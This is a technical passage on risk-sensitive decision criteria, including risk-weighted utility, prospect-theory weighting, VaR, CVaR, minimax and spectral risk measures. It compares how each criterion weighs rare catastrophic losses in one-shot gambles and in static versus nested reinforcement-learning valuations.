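In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak presents a theory that has the same mathematical form as rank-dependent utility but is meant as an account of what rational agents may prefer. Philosophers dispute whether such preferences are rational. The agent knows the true probabilities, and its risk function r expresses how much it cares about improving on the worst case when the improvement is uncertain.

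The outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ run from worst to best, and u is an ordinary utility function. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(at least xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with probability 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4, which makes the agent cautious.

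With linear utility and r(x) = x², policy B is worth

−L + (1 − p)² × L = −(2p − p²) × L

The catastrophe has a decision weight of 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², so its weight ratio is 2 − p, which never exceeds 2. The critical loss is 500,000, half the risk-neutral figure. The effect is this small because the decision weight is the probability that at least one of two independent attempts ends in catastrophe. The agent therefore treats policy B as if it had to run the policy twice and keep the worse result.

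With r(x) = x^k, the weight ratio approaches k for rare losses, so a higher power increases caution by a larger fixed factor. Matching the Tversky-Kahneman critical loss of 13,800 would take a k of about 72. But Buchak's theory doesn't require a power function. With r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), the weight of the catastrophe is exactly √p, and the critical loss falls to 1,000.

### The slope at zero

When the sizes of losses are not transformed, rare losses dominate exactly when the weight ratio w(p)/p grows without limit as p shrinks to zero, which means that w has infinite slope at zero. If the slope is instead a finite number s above zero, the critical loss is approximately c/(sp) for small p, much as it was for the weight 100p.

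For Buchak's theory, the relevant w is 1 − r(1 − p), so its slope at zero is the slope of r at 1. That slope is 2 for r(x) = x². Near zero, the Tversky-Kahneman function behaves like p^0.69 and its weight ratio like p^(−0.31), which has no upper limit. Prelec's weight ratio grows faster still. With c = 1 and losses at face value, the critical losses are:

| Probability p | Risk-neutral | Buchak, r(x) = x² | Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.69 | Prelec, α = 0.65 |
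|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 577 | 69 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 13,800 | 247 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 331,000 | 768 |

Under Prelec's function the critical loss grows more slowly than any power of 1/p, though still faster than the logarithm that entropic risk produces.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami classify weighting functions by this limit and find that the standard ones all have an infinite slope at zero. They consider this a defect, because they think most people ignore very small probabilities. An S-shaped function has the opposite property. If α is above 1 in Prelec's formula, the weight ratio goes to zero, and with α = 2 the critical loss in the test case is about 10⁸³. The agent would still pay to avoid a loss of that size, but for practical purposes it ignores the catastrophe.

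Ordinary experiments can't determine the slope at zero. Two weighting functions can be almost identical at every probability from 0.01 to 0.99, yet one can have a finite slope at zero and the other an infinite one. Whether rare losses dominate therefore depends on which formula researchers chose to fit to the data.

Technical assumptions can also unintentionally determine whether rare losses can dominate. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) requires w to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that some finite number limits its slope everywhere. The same number limits the weight ratio, so rare losses taken at face value can't dominate. Yet the paper's two example weighting functions, the Tversky-Kahneman and Prelec formulas, violate the requirement at zero.

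### Adding the value function

The slope of w at zero is decisive only if the disvalue of a loss equals its size. In general, the critical loss L satisfies the condition that w(p) times the disvalue of L equals the disvalue of c. Entropic risk, for example, uses an exponential disvalue, which makes rare losses dominate even if w(p) = p.

Prospect theory bends the other way. Its exponent of 0.88 makes a huge loss count for less than its size, so without any probability weighting the agent would be more tolerant of catastrophes than a risk-neutral one, with a critical loss of 6.6 million. The two distortions work against each other. If β is the value exponent for losses, the condition is

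w(p) × 2.25 × L^β = 2.25 × c^β

The loss-aversion factor cancels, and the critical loss is c × w(p)^(−1/β). Lowering β from 1 to 0.88 raises it from 13,800 to about 50,700 with the Tversky-Kahneman weights, and from 247 to about 525 with Prelec's weights.

Loss aversion cancels only because the agent counts the cost c as a loss. If the agent instead takes policy A's outcome as its reference point, policy B offers a gain of 1 if all goes well and a loss of L − 1 otherwise. Losses now count 2.25 times as much as gains, so the critical loss drops to about 20,100. The outcomes and probabilities have not changed, so a programmer who uses prospect theory has to choose the reference point carefully.

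For small p, the Tversky-Kahneman function is close to p^δ, so the critical loss is roughly c × p^(−δ/β). Rare losses dominate only if the critical loss grows more slowly than 1/p as p falls, which requires the probability exponent δ to be smaller than the value exponent β. With δ = 0.69 and β = 0.88, this condition holds, and the critical loss grows as p^(−0.78).

Other estimates give very different answers. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, collect exponents from seven studies. Tversky and Kahneman and a later paper by Abdellaoui estimated them for losses, while Wu and Gonzalez and Camerer and Ho studied gains. Here are the critical losses that the four pairs imply if one applies all of them to the test case:

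| Study | Value exponent | Probability exponent | Critical loss for p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui (losses) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 36,800 |
| Tversky and Kahneman (losses) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 50,700 |
| Wu and Gonzalez (gains) | 0.52 | 0.71 | 156 million |
| Camerer and Ho (gains) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.2 billion |

The last two rows use estimates for gains, so they are not evidence about how people treat losses, but they do show how sensitive the result is to the exponents. All four studies find that people overweight small probabilities, yet with the last two pairs of exponents the agent would accept catastrophic risks that a risk-neutral agent would pay to avoid.

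### The return of the St. Petersburg paradox

The same comparison of exponents appears in the St. Petersburg lottery, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A player wins $2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prize contributes $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but by Wakker's account people would usually pay no more than about $4 to play. Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the prize instead, which makes the lottery worth exactly $4.

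Prospect theory brings the paradox back, as Blavatskyy shows in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* with a short calculation. Let α be the value exponent for gains and γ the probability exponent. A prize of 2ⁿ has a value of 2^(αn). Its decision weight is w(2^(1−n)) − w(2⁻ⁿ), which for large n is close to (2^γ − 1) × 2^(−γn). The prize therefore contributes about

(2^γ − 1) × 2^((α − γ)n)

and the sum is finite only if α is smaller than γ. With Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88 and 0.61, each contribution is about 21% larger than the one before. The agent would pay any price to play.

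If the player loses 2ⁿ instead of winning it, the exponents are 0.88 and 0.69. Each contribution is then about 14% larger than the last, so the lottery is infinitely bad. This result is closely related to domination, because each term of the sum pairs a loss of size 1/p with a weight proportional to p^δ. If the products keep growing as p shrinks, the sum is infinite, and a loss much smaller than 1/p is enough to make the agent pay c.

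Rieger and Wang prove that a lottery with a finite expected value can have an infinite value under prospect theory. Excluding lotteries with infinite expected value, on the grounds that nobody can offer one, therefore doesn't guarantee finite values, as it does for gains under expected utility with a concave utility function. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability x^(−k), for every x above 1. The expected loss is finite if k is above 1, but with the exponents 0.88 and 0.69 the prospect-theory value is finite only if k is above about 1.28. At k = 1.2 the expected loss is 6, but the agent would give up any finite amount to avoid it. Prashanth and colleagues give a similar example in which w is a cube root and k is 2. Prelec's function assigns an infinite value to every loss with a tail of this kind, whatever k is, and so does entropic risk.

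Rieger and Wang discuss four remedies, three of which also stop rare losses from dominating. One does so directly by requiring the value exponent to be smaller than the probability exponent, but most of the estimates they collect violate that condition. A bounded value function has a stronger effect. If no loss can have a disvalue above M, then once w(p) × M is below the disvalue of c, the agent won't give up c to prevent a catastrophe with probability p or lower, however large it is.

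Their own proposal is a cubic weighting function with a finite slope at zero. One version is

w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p

with b between 0 and 1. Its slope at zero is 3 − 2b, so the weight ratio stays below 3. A second parameter in the general version moves the point where overweighting ends, but even then the ratio can't reach 4. Combined with a value exponent of 0.88, every function in the family gives the test case a critical loss of more than 1.3 million. The repaired theory still overweights a one-in-a-million loss, but it makes the agent less cautious than a risk-neutral one.

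The remaining remedy keeps the theory unchanged and restricts the losses, either by limiting their size or by requiring the probability of extreme losses to decrease exponentially. A discounted MDP with bounded losses per step already meets this condition, so its prospect-theory value is always finite. With the original parameters, though, the critical loss in the test case is still 50,700.

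## Quantile cut-offs, tail averages and the worst case

The weighting functions of Prelec and of Tversky and Kahneman are smooth curves intended to describe people's choices. Banks and reinforcement learning researchers more often use a cut-off. They choose a probability α, such as 0.05, and judge a policy by its worst 5% of outcomes. How much a rare catastrophe affects that judgement depends on how they reduce those outcomes to a single number.

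Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with probability α or less. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The minimax criterion ranks policies by their worst possible loss alone. All three fit the rank-dependent formula from the previous section, with these weighting functions:

VaR: w(p) = 0 if p ≤ α, and 1 if p > α

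CVaR: w(p) = p/α if p ≤ α, and 1 if p > α

Minimax: w(p) = 1 for every p above 0

With α = 0.05, they give the following decision weights to the three-outcome gamble from the previous section:

| Loss | Probability | VaR | CVaR | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the gamble | | 10 | 28 | 100 |

CVaR averages the losses over the worst 5% of outcomes, which are made up of the whole 1% chance of losing 100 and half of the 8% chance of losing 10. VaR is 10 because, counting down from the largest loss, the cumulative probability passes 0.05 at that loss. VaR would still be 10 if the largest loss were a million.

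### The test case under each valuation

Policy A loses 1 for certain, so all three valuations are 1. Policy B loses L with a probability of one in a million, which is below 0.05, so its VaR is 0. An agent that minimizes VaR therefore chooses policy B however large L is, and there is no critical loss. It would do the same even if the probability of catastrophe were 4.9%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this a very serious shortcoming, because VaR can't distinguish a tail slightly worse than the threshold from an overwhelming one.

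The CVaR of policy B is (p/α) × L. The critical loss is therefore cα/p, or 50,000, which is a twentieth of the risk-neutral critical loss. Under minimax, policy B is evaluated at its worst-case loss, L, so the agent rejects it if L is above 1.

| Probability p | Risk-neutral | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | none | 5 | 1 |
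| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | none | 500 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | none | 50,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000,000 | none | 5,000,000 | 1 |

For loss probabilities below α, the critical loss in the CVaR column stays at a twentieth of the risk-neutral one, so rare losses don't dominate. An agent with the Tversky-Kahneman weights is slightly less cautious than the CVaR agent when the probability is 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in 100 million its critical loss is about a fifteenth of the CVaR agent's.

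Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, write that safety-critical applications use measures such as CVaR to prevent rare but catastrophic events. In the test case, CVaR prevents the catastrophe only if L is above 50,000. (They also point out that the CVaR of a whole trajectory has no ordinary Bellman equation.)

The factor of 20 is 1/α, the highest weight ratio any outcome can have. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe CVaR as a game in which an opponent changes the probabilities to make the outcome as bad as possible. The opponent can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. In the test case it can raise the probability of the catastrophe from 0.000001 to 0.00002, but it couldn't raise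 a probability of zero.

### Three definitions of a tail average

Many papers define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces it this way, although its algorithm averages over quantiles. For a continuous distribution the two methods give the same value. But policy B has only two outcomes, both at least as large as its VaR of 0, so the conditional average is the ordinary expected loss, and the critical loss goes back to 1,000,000.

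Averaging only the losses strictly larger than VaR has the opposite effect. The catastrophe is then the only outcome included, so policy B is worth L and the critical loss is 1. A programmer working from a loose description of CVaR could build any of these three agents.

Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid the problem with a formula that works for every distribution:

CVaR(X) = min over s of s + (1/α) × E[max(X − s, 0)]

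Here s is a trial threshold, and the second term is the expected amount by which the loss exceeds s, divided by α. For policy B, s = 0 gives pL/α and s = L gives L, and no other threshold gives a lower value than both. CVaR is the smaller of the two, so it equals pL/α when p is below α and L otherwise. The formula is also convenient to compute with, because linear programming can often minimize it.

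### Shrinking the tail

A designer who wants more caution can lower α. For p = 0.000001 and c = 1, the critical loss under CVaR changes as follows:

| α | Weight ratio of the catastrophe | Critical loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.0000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

At α = 1 the tail includes every outcome, so CVaR is the expected loss. Once α falls to p, the tail contains only the catastrophe, so CVaR is the same as minimax and lowering α further has no effect. VaR also becomes the same as minimax, but it jumps from giving the catastrophe no weight to giving it full weight as α falls past p.

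When p is above α, making the catastrophe less likely doesn't improve the agent's CVaR unless the probability falls below α. In the Russian roulette example, suppose death is a loss of fixed size and α = 0.05. One bullet already gives a 1/6 chance of death, so CVaR equals the full loss for any number of bullets from one to six. The agent would therefore accept any certain loss smaller than the loss from death to remove the last bullet, but would give up nothing to go from four bullets to three.

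With a small α, CVaR also ignores most outcomes. Suppose two policies both lose 10 in their worst 5% of outcomes, but in the other 95% one loses 9 and the other loses nothing. At α = 0.05 both have a CVaR of 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses the existing term "blindness to success" for this problem. One remedy is to average CVaR with the ordinary mean. Smaller tails are also harder to estimate because fewer observations fall inside them (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*).

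### Planning for the worst case

In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) proposed minimax as an alternative to expected value in MDPs and presented a counterpart to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience. Heger's version finds policies that minimize the worst-case total discounted cost.

The Bellman equation needs only one change. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over next states with the worst next state that has a positive probability. With discounting and in terms of rewards, the equation is

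v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over s′ of v(s′)]

The transition probabilities no longer appear, except to determine which states are possible.

Suppose that the can-collecting robot always finds exactly 2 cans in a successful search and that waiting leaves its battery unchanged. The minimax robot searches while its battery is high. Once the battery is low, it waits for people to bring it cans and never recharges. Waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Recharging is worth only 9.9, because in the worst case the next search uses up the new charge. A risk-neutral robot in the same position would keep searching, and its expected value would be 15.7.

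This supports the claim in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case criterion is typically too restrictive. The criterion also can't distinguish between policies that all carry some chance of the same catastrophe. They have the same worst case, so the agent is indifferent between a risk of one in a million and a risk of one in two.

### Reversals at the threshold

The choice of α is usually a convention, so it would be worrying if a small change in it reversed the agent's decisions. Suppose policy C loses 1,000 with probability 0.049, policy D loses 10 with probability 0.051, and both otherwise lose nothing. The expected loss is 49 for C and 0.51 for D.

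| α | VaR of C | VaR of D | Choice under VaR | CVaR of C | CVaR of D | Choice under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 1,000 | 10 | D | 1,000 | 10 | D |
| 0.050 | 0 | 10 | C | 980 | 10 | D |
| 0.052 | 0 | 0 | either | 942 | 9.8 | D |

Raising α from 0.048 to 0.050 makes the VaR agent switch to the policy with almost a hundred times the expected loss. At α = 0.050, the loss of 1,000 lies just beyond the cut-off and the loss of 10 lies just inside it. The agent would make the same choice if the larger loss were a billion instead of 1,000.

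A small change in α can also reverse the agent's choice under CVaR. If L is 50,500 in the test case, policy B has a CVaR of 1.01 at α = 0.050 and 0.99 at α = 0.051, so the agent switches from policy A to policy B. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, changes continuously with α. A small change in α can therefore reverse the choice only between policies whose CVaRs are already nearly equal.

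### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

- If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger either.
- Adding a sure loss raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
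- The risk of two losses together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. This property is subadditivity.

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 0.03, and α is 0.05. Each bond has a VaR of 0, but the chance that one of them defaults is 0.06, above α, so the pair has a VaR of 100. With CVaR, each bond has a risk of 60 and the pair has a risk of 100, which is less than the sum of 120.

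Entropic risk isn't coherent either. With λ = 1, doubling the stakes of a coin flip between losing nothing and losing 10 raises its entropic risk from 9.3 to 19.3, which is more than double. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a loss twice as large should count for more than twice as much. CVaR doubles when the stakes double, so it avoids the problem with units that λ has.

### Spectral risk measures and the limit on the weight ratio

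Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, worked out which weightings of sorted outcomes are coherent. Let q(u) be the loss at position u, where u runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The valuation is

∫ φ(u) × q(u) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The function φ, the spectrum, says how much weight each position gets. The valuation is coherent exactly when φ is never negative, never increases as outcomes get better, and has a total of 1. Acerbi calls these valuations spectral risk measures.

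For simulated returns, φ becomes a list of weights for the order statistics (the returns sorted by size). With 1,000 returns and α = 0.05, CVaR gives each of the 50 worst a weight of 1/50. VaR puts all its weight on a single return near the fiftieth worst and none on the worse ones, so it breaks the rule that worse outcomes must count at least as much as better ones. The Tversky-Kahneman function also breaks this rule, because its weights rise again near the best outcomes.

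The spectrum is the slope of the weighting function w, so its value near u = 0 sets the limit on the weight ratio of a rare loss. Moghimi and Ku list six spectra, and the parameters here are illustrative:

| Spectrum | Highest weight ratio | Critical loss for p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual power, parameter 2 | 2 | 500,000 |
| Half mean, half CVaR with α = 0.05 | 10.5 | 95,200 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 20 | 50,000 |
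| Exponential, parameter 20 | 20 | 50,000 |
| Wang, parameter −1 | no limit | 11,500 |
| Proportional hazard, parameter 2 | no limit | 1,000 |

The first row is Buchak's theory with r(x) = x², and the last is the √p rule. (The Wang formula, as Moghimi and Ku print it, needs a negative parameter to give worse outcomes more weight.) All six are coherent, but rare losses dominate under the last two, so coherence doesn't determine whether a loss with a tiny probability can decide the policy. Expected loss and minimax are also coherent.

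Moghimi and Ku's method for finding good policies uses a formula that holds only for bounded spectra, which rules out the last two rows. Boundedness is a technical requirement, but like the Lipschitz condition of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, it also prevents rare losses from dominating.

The limit on the weight ratio also limits how much the agent will give up to remove a risk. If losses are never negative, a CVaR agent with α = 0.05 will give up at most 20 times the expected loss, while the √p rule puts no limit on that multiple.

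The limit also keeps the valuation finite whenever the expected loss is finite. The fat-tailed loss from the previous section has an expected value of 6 and a CVaR of about 73 at α = 0.05, but it is infinitely bad under prospect theory and entropic risk.

However, protection weakens as catastrophes get rarer, unless the designer keeps lowering α. To keep the critical loss at 50,000 for a catastrophe with a probability of one in 100 million, α would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the agent would then ignore differences among the best 99.95% of outcomes.

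## Applying the weights at each step or to the whole trajectory

In a single gamble, a CVaR agent with α = 0.05 gives a catastrophe at most 20 times its true probability. An MDP involves a sequence of gambles, so the designer has to decide whether to apply the weights at each step or to the whole trajectory. The limit is still 20 if they apply to the whole trajectory, but weights applied at each step can multiply the catastrophe's probability by 400 over two steps.

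A static valuation applies the weighting once, to the probability distribution of the trajectory's total loss. A nested valuation applies it again at every step. It works backwards from the end like the Bellman equation, but it replaces the average over next states with a risk-weighted value ρ:

V(s) = ℓ(s, a) + γ × ρ(V(s′))

Here ℓ(s, a) is the immediate loss from the action the policy takes in s, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state. The static and nested valuations are identical if ρ is the expected value, but they differ for most other choices of ρ.

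Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, require only that larger losses never lower ρ, that adding a sure loss raise it by exactly that amount, and that a loss of zero have a value of zero. They don't require risk aversion, because they want to include people who are cautious in some states and reckless in others. The Tversky-Kahneman weights meet these conditions if losses are left untransformed, but the exponent of 0.88 in prospect theory's value function violates the second.

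If ρ is CVaR, the result is iterated CVaR. Du and colleagues recommend it where catastrophic states are unacceptable, such as when an unmanned helicopter flies near workers. They consider static CVaR more suitable where bad outcomes are costly but not fatal, such as in finance.

### A thousand small risks

Suppose policy B runs for 1,000 steps. Each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of losing L, and the process ends if that happens. The total probability of the loss is about 0.001.

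Under the static valuation, the Tversky-Kahneman function turns this total into a decision weight of 0.0084. Under the nested valuation, the agent gives the catastrophe a weight of w(0.000001) = 0.0000724 at every step and the remaining weight to carrying on. Over 1,000 steps the total weight is

1 − (1 − 0.0000724)^1000 ≈ 0.070

With losses at face value, the valuations compare as follows:

| Valuation | Static weight | Nested weight |
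|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.69 | 0.0084 | 0.070 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 0.030 | 0.98 |

If policy A's total loss is 1, applying the Tversky-Kahneman weights at each step instead of to the whole trajectory lowers the critical loss from 119 to 14. With Prelec's function, an agent that applies the weights at each step treats a one-in-a-thousand risk as almost certain.

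CVaR has a weight ratio of 20 for every probability below α, so it makes little difference whether the agent weights 1,000 small risks separately or weights their total. The Tversky-Kahneman ratio rises from 8.4 at a probability of one in a thousand to 72 at one in a million, so dividing a risk into smaller pieces increases its total weight.

The nested Tversky-Kahneman weight therefore depends on how often the agent acts. Dividing every step into 1,000 shorter ones without changing the total risk raises it from 0.070 to 0.46, but leaves the nested CVaR weight at 0.02.

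Static and nested CVaR agree here only because the total risk is far below α. Over 50,000 steps, when the total risk is 0.049, the static weight is 0.98 but the nested weight is only 0.63. Muni and colleagues cite earlier work that found nested valuations often lead to overly conservative behaviour, but in this case the nested agent is less cautious than the static one. The difference is larger with VaR. Each step's risk is below 0.05, so nested VaR gives the catastrophe no weight however long the process runs. Static VaR gives it full weight after about 51,300 steps, when the total risk passes 0.05.

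### Two accidents in a row

Suppose the catastrophe requires two accidents in succession, each with a probability of 0.001, such as a vehicle's main brake failing and then its backup. The probability of both is one in a million, as in the original test case.

| Valuation | Static weight | Nested weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.69 | 0.0000724 | 0.0000708 |
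| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 0.0040 | 0.00089 |

After the first accident, the agent has a 0.001 chance of losing L, so the CVaR of its loss is 0.02L. At the start, it has a 0.001 chance of reaching that state, so the nested CVaR is 0.02 × 0.02L = 0.0004L. Nested CVaR applies the factor of 20 twice, while static CVaR applies it once, to the combined probability.

With the Tversky-Kahneman function, weighting each step now gives almost the same result as weighting the whole trajectory, although the two differed greatly in the previous example. They nearly agree because the function is close to p^0.69 for small p, and a power of a product equals the product of the powers. Prelec's function falls more slowly than any power of p as p approaches zero, so nesting it makes the agent less cautious about the chain of accidents.

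The two examples differ because probabilities add when a loss can occur at any of many moments, and multiply when it requires a chain of events. For static and nested valuations to agree, the weighting function has to preserve sums in the first case and products in the second. CVaR roughly preserves sums of small probabilities, and the Tversky-Kahneman function roughly preserves products. Only w(p) = p preserves both exactly.

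Du and colleagues show that the weight ratio for iterated CVaR over H steps can be as high as 1/α^(H−1). Suppose a catastrophe requires ten events in a row, each with a probability of 0.05. Its total probability is about one in 10 trillion, but the event at each step makes up the entire worst 5% of outcomes, so iterated CVaR gives the catastrophe a weight of 1. The agent would accept any certain loss smaller than L to avoid it. Rare losses can therefore dominate under iterated CVaR when their rarity comes from a long chain of events. If they result from a single unlikely transition, the earlier limit of 20 on the weight ratio still holds.

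### Plans that the agent later rejects

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if the original solution remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again after learning some of the random outcomes. Problems with static valuations are often not time-consistent.

Suppose that after the first accident the agent can pay 1 to prevent the second. Let L be 200, and let the agent minimize static CVaR with α = 0.05. At the start, a plan to pay carries a 0.001 chance of losing 1, which has a CVaR of 0.02. A plan not to pay carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200, which has a CVaR of only 0.004, so the agent plans not to pay. If the first accident happens, the agent faces a 0.001 chance of losing 200. The CVaR of that risk is 4, so it would now rather pay, even though its plan had already allowed for the first accident.

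The table gives the critical loss for this choice at both times:

| Valuation | Planning at the start | After the first accident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 1 | 7.45 | 7.45 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.05 | 50 | 50 |
| Static, Tversky and Kahneman weights | 116 | 119 |
| Static, Prelec weights | 7.4 | 33.5 |

At the start, both the payment and the catastrophe belong to the worst 5% of outcomes. Static CVaR multiplies both probabilities by 20, so the factor cancels and the agent plans as if risk-neutral. Prelec's weights produce the opposite reversal. If L is 20, the agent plans to pay for protection but refuses after the first accident.

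Nested CVaR avoids the reversal because the agent plans with the same valuation it will apply after the accident. But the result is harder to interpret because, as Muni and colleagues point out, it doesn't necessarily correspond to the tail of the total return.

### Commitment, foresight and naivety

A time-inconsistent agent's behaviour depends on whether it can bind itself and whether it foresees its change of mind. In the CVaR example with L = 200, a committed agent binds itself not to pay and keeps its risk at 0.004. A sophisticated agent that can't bind itself knows it will pay after an accident, so it correctly puts its risk at 0.02. At the start, it would give up as much as 0.016 to remove the option of paying. (Money-pump arguments against such preferences rely on similar behaviour.) A naive agent expects to follow its plan not to pay, so it puts its risk at 0.004, but it pays if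 an accident happens.

*Until the Bitter End* (Ebert and Strack, 2015) proves that under prospect theory, a naive agent that can bet in continuous time for as long as it likes never chooses to stop, even if it loses money on average. In a casino, it therefore almost surely continues until it is bankrupt.

The proof starts with a gambler who is offered a fair bet, with a 5% chance of winning 19 and a 95% chance of losing 1. The Tversky-Kahneman functions give the gain a weight of 0.132 and the loss a weight of 0.850. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and outcomes are otherwise taken at face value, the gain contributes 2.50 and the loss subtracts 1.91, so the gambler accepts. The gambler would still accept if the prize were only 15, despite losing 0.20 per bet on average.

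The gambler can create this bet even if a casino doesn't offer it directly, by planning to stop after a small loss and otherwise to continue until it has won a large amount. Once the small loss occurs, another plan of the same kind looks attractive, so the gambler continues. This happens at every level of wealth.

The overweighting of small probabilities that makes an agent insure against a rare loss can also lead it, through a series of small bets, to almost certain ruin. This requires probability weighting to be strong relative to loss aversion. Ebert and Strack show that it is enough if the slopes of the weighting functions, at 0 for gains and at 1 for losses, both exceed the loss-aversion factor. Both slopes are infinite for the Tversky-Kahneman functions, so they meet this condition.

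The gambler also needs access to bets with a small chance of a large gain. In an earlier model by Nicholas Barberis, a casino offers at most five 50-50 bets. Towards the end, too few bets remain to combine into a small chance of a large gain, so the gambler stops. Naive gamblers typically enter planning to quit if they lose, but then continue when losing and quit when winning. When Ebert and Strack replace the 50-50 bets with bets on a single roulette number, the naive gambler never stops, whatever the time limit.

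*Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that the result also depends on the gambler following a fixed rule. A gambler who can choose at random whether to stop may quit voluntarily. Ebert and Strack regard the prediction of endless gambling as unrealistic and take it as a problem for combining prospect theory with naivety.

### Why undiscounted entropic risk is consistent

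Entropic risk gives the same critical loss before and after the first accident because its nested and static versions are the same without discounting. At each step, the nested valuation takes a logarithm to convert the future into a sure loss. The calculation for the step before then takes the exponential of that loss:

exp(λ × (1/λ) × ln E[exp(λX)]) = E[exp(λX)]

The logarithms and exponentials cancel at each step back to the start, leaving the static valuation, which is the logarithm of the expected exponential of the total loss.

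Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write that, without discounting, the static and nested problems are equivalent for all the valuations in their survey, including CVaR. This is true for entropic risk but not in general for CVaR. In the two-accident example, which has no discounting, the nested CVaR is 20 times the static CVaR.

With discounting, even entropic risk becomes inconsistent. The survey gives an example from Jaquette (1976) in which the agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. The riskier gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.5, each choice counts a quarter as much as the one before.

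A risk-neutral agent always takes the riskier gamble, which pays 2 on average instead of 1.4. With λ = 1, the nested entropic agent always takes the safer one. The static entropic agent plans to take the safer gamble once and the riskier one every time after that, because discounting effectively shrinks λ for later stakes. Two steps later, the problem is the same as it was at the start, so an agent that recalculates will choose the safer gamble again. A naive agent does this every time and keeps postponing the switch to the riskier gamble. Its initial plan has an entropic value of 1.64, but the policy it follows is worth only 1.53.

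### Optimizing static CVaR with a budget

The best policy for static CVaR can depend on past losses as well as the current state, but the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. Once the threshold in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula is fixed, the agent only has to minimize the expected excess of its total loss over that threshold. The effect of a new loss on this excess depends on how much of the threshold earlier losses have used up, so the agent has to track that amount along with the current state.

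Muni and colleagues credit the standard solution to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who add a budget b to the state. It starts at the threshold, and after a loss of ℓ it becomes

b′ = (b − ℓ) / γ

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget into the units of the next step. The state and the budget together contain everything the agent needs, so dynamic programming works again. The agent finds the best policy for every starting budget and then chooses the budget that gives the lowest CVaR.

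This explains the static CVaR agent's plan in the two-accident example. Its best starting budget is zero, so every unit of loss counts fully towards the excess, and the agent minimizes expected loss from then on. Keeping that budget after the first accident commits the agent to its plan, so it doesn't accept a certain loss of 1 to avoid a 0.001 chance of losing 200. It departs from the plan only if it recalculates its CVaR from scratch, which gives it a new budget.

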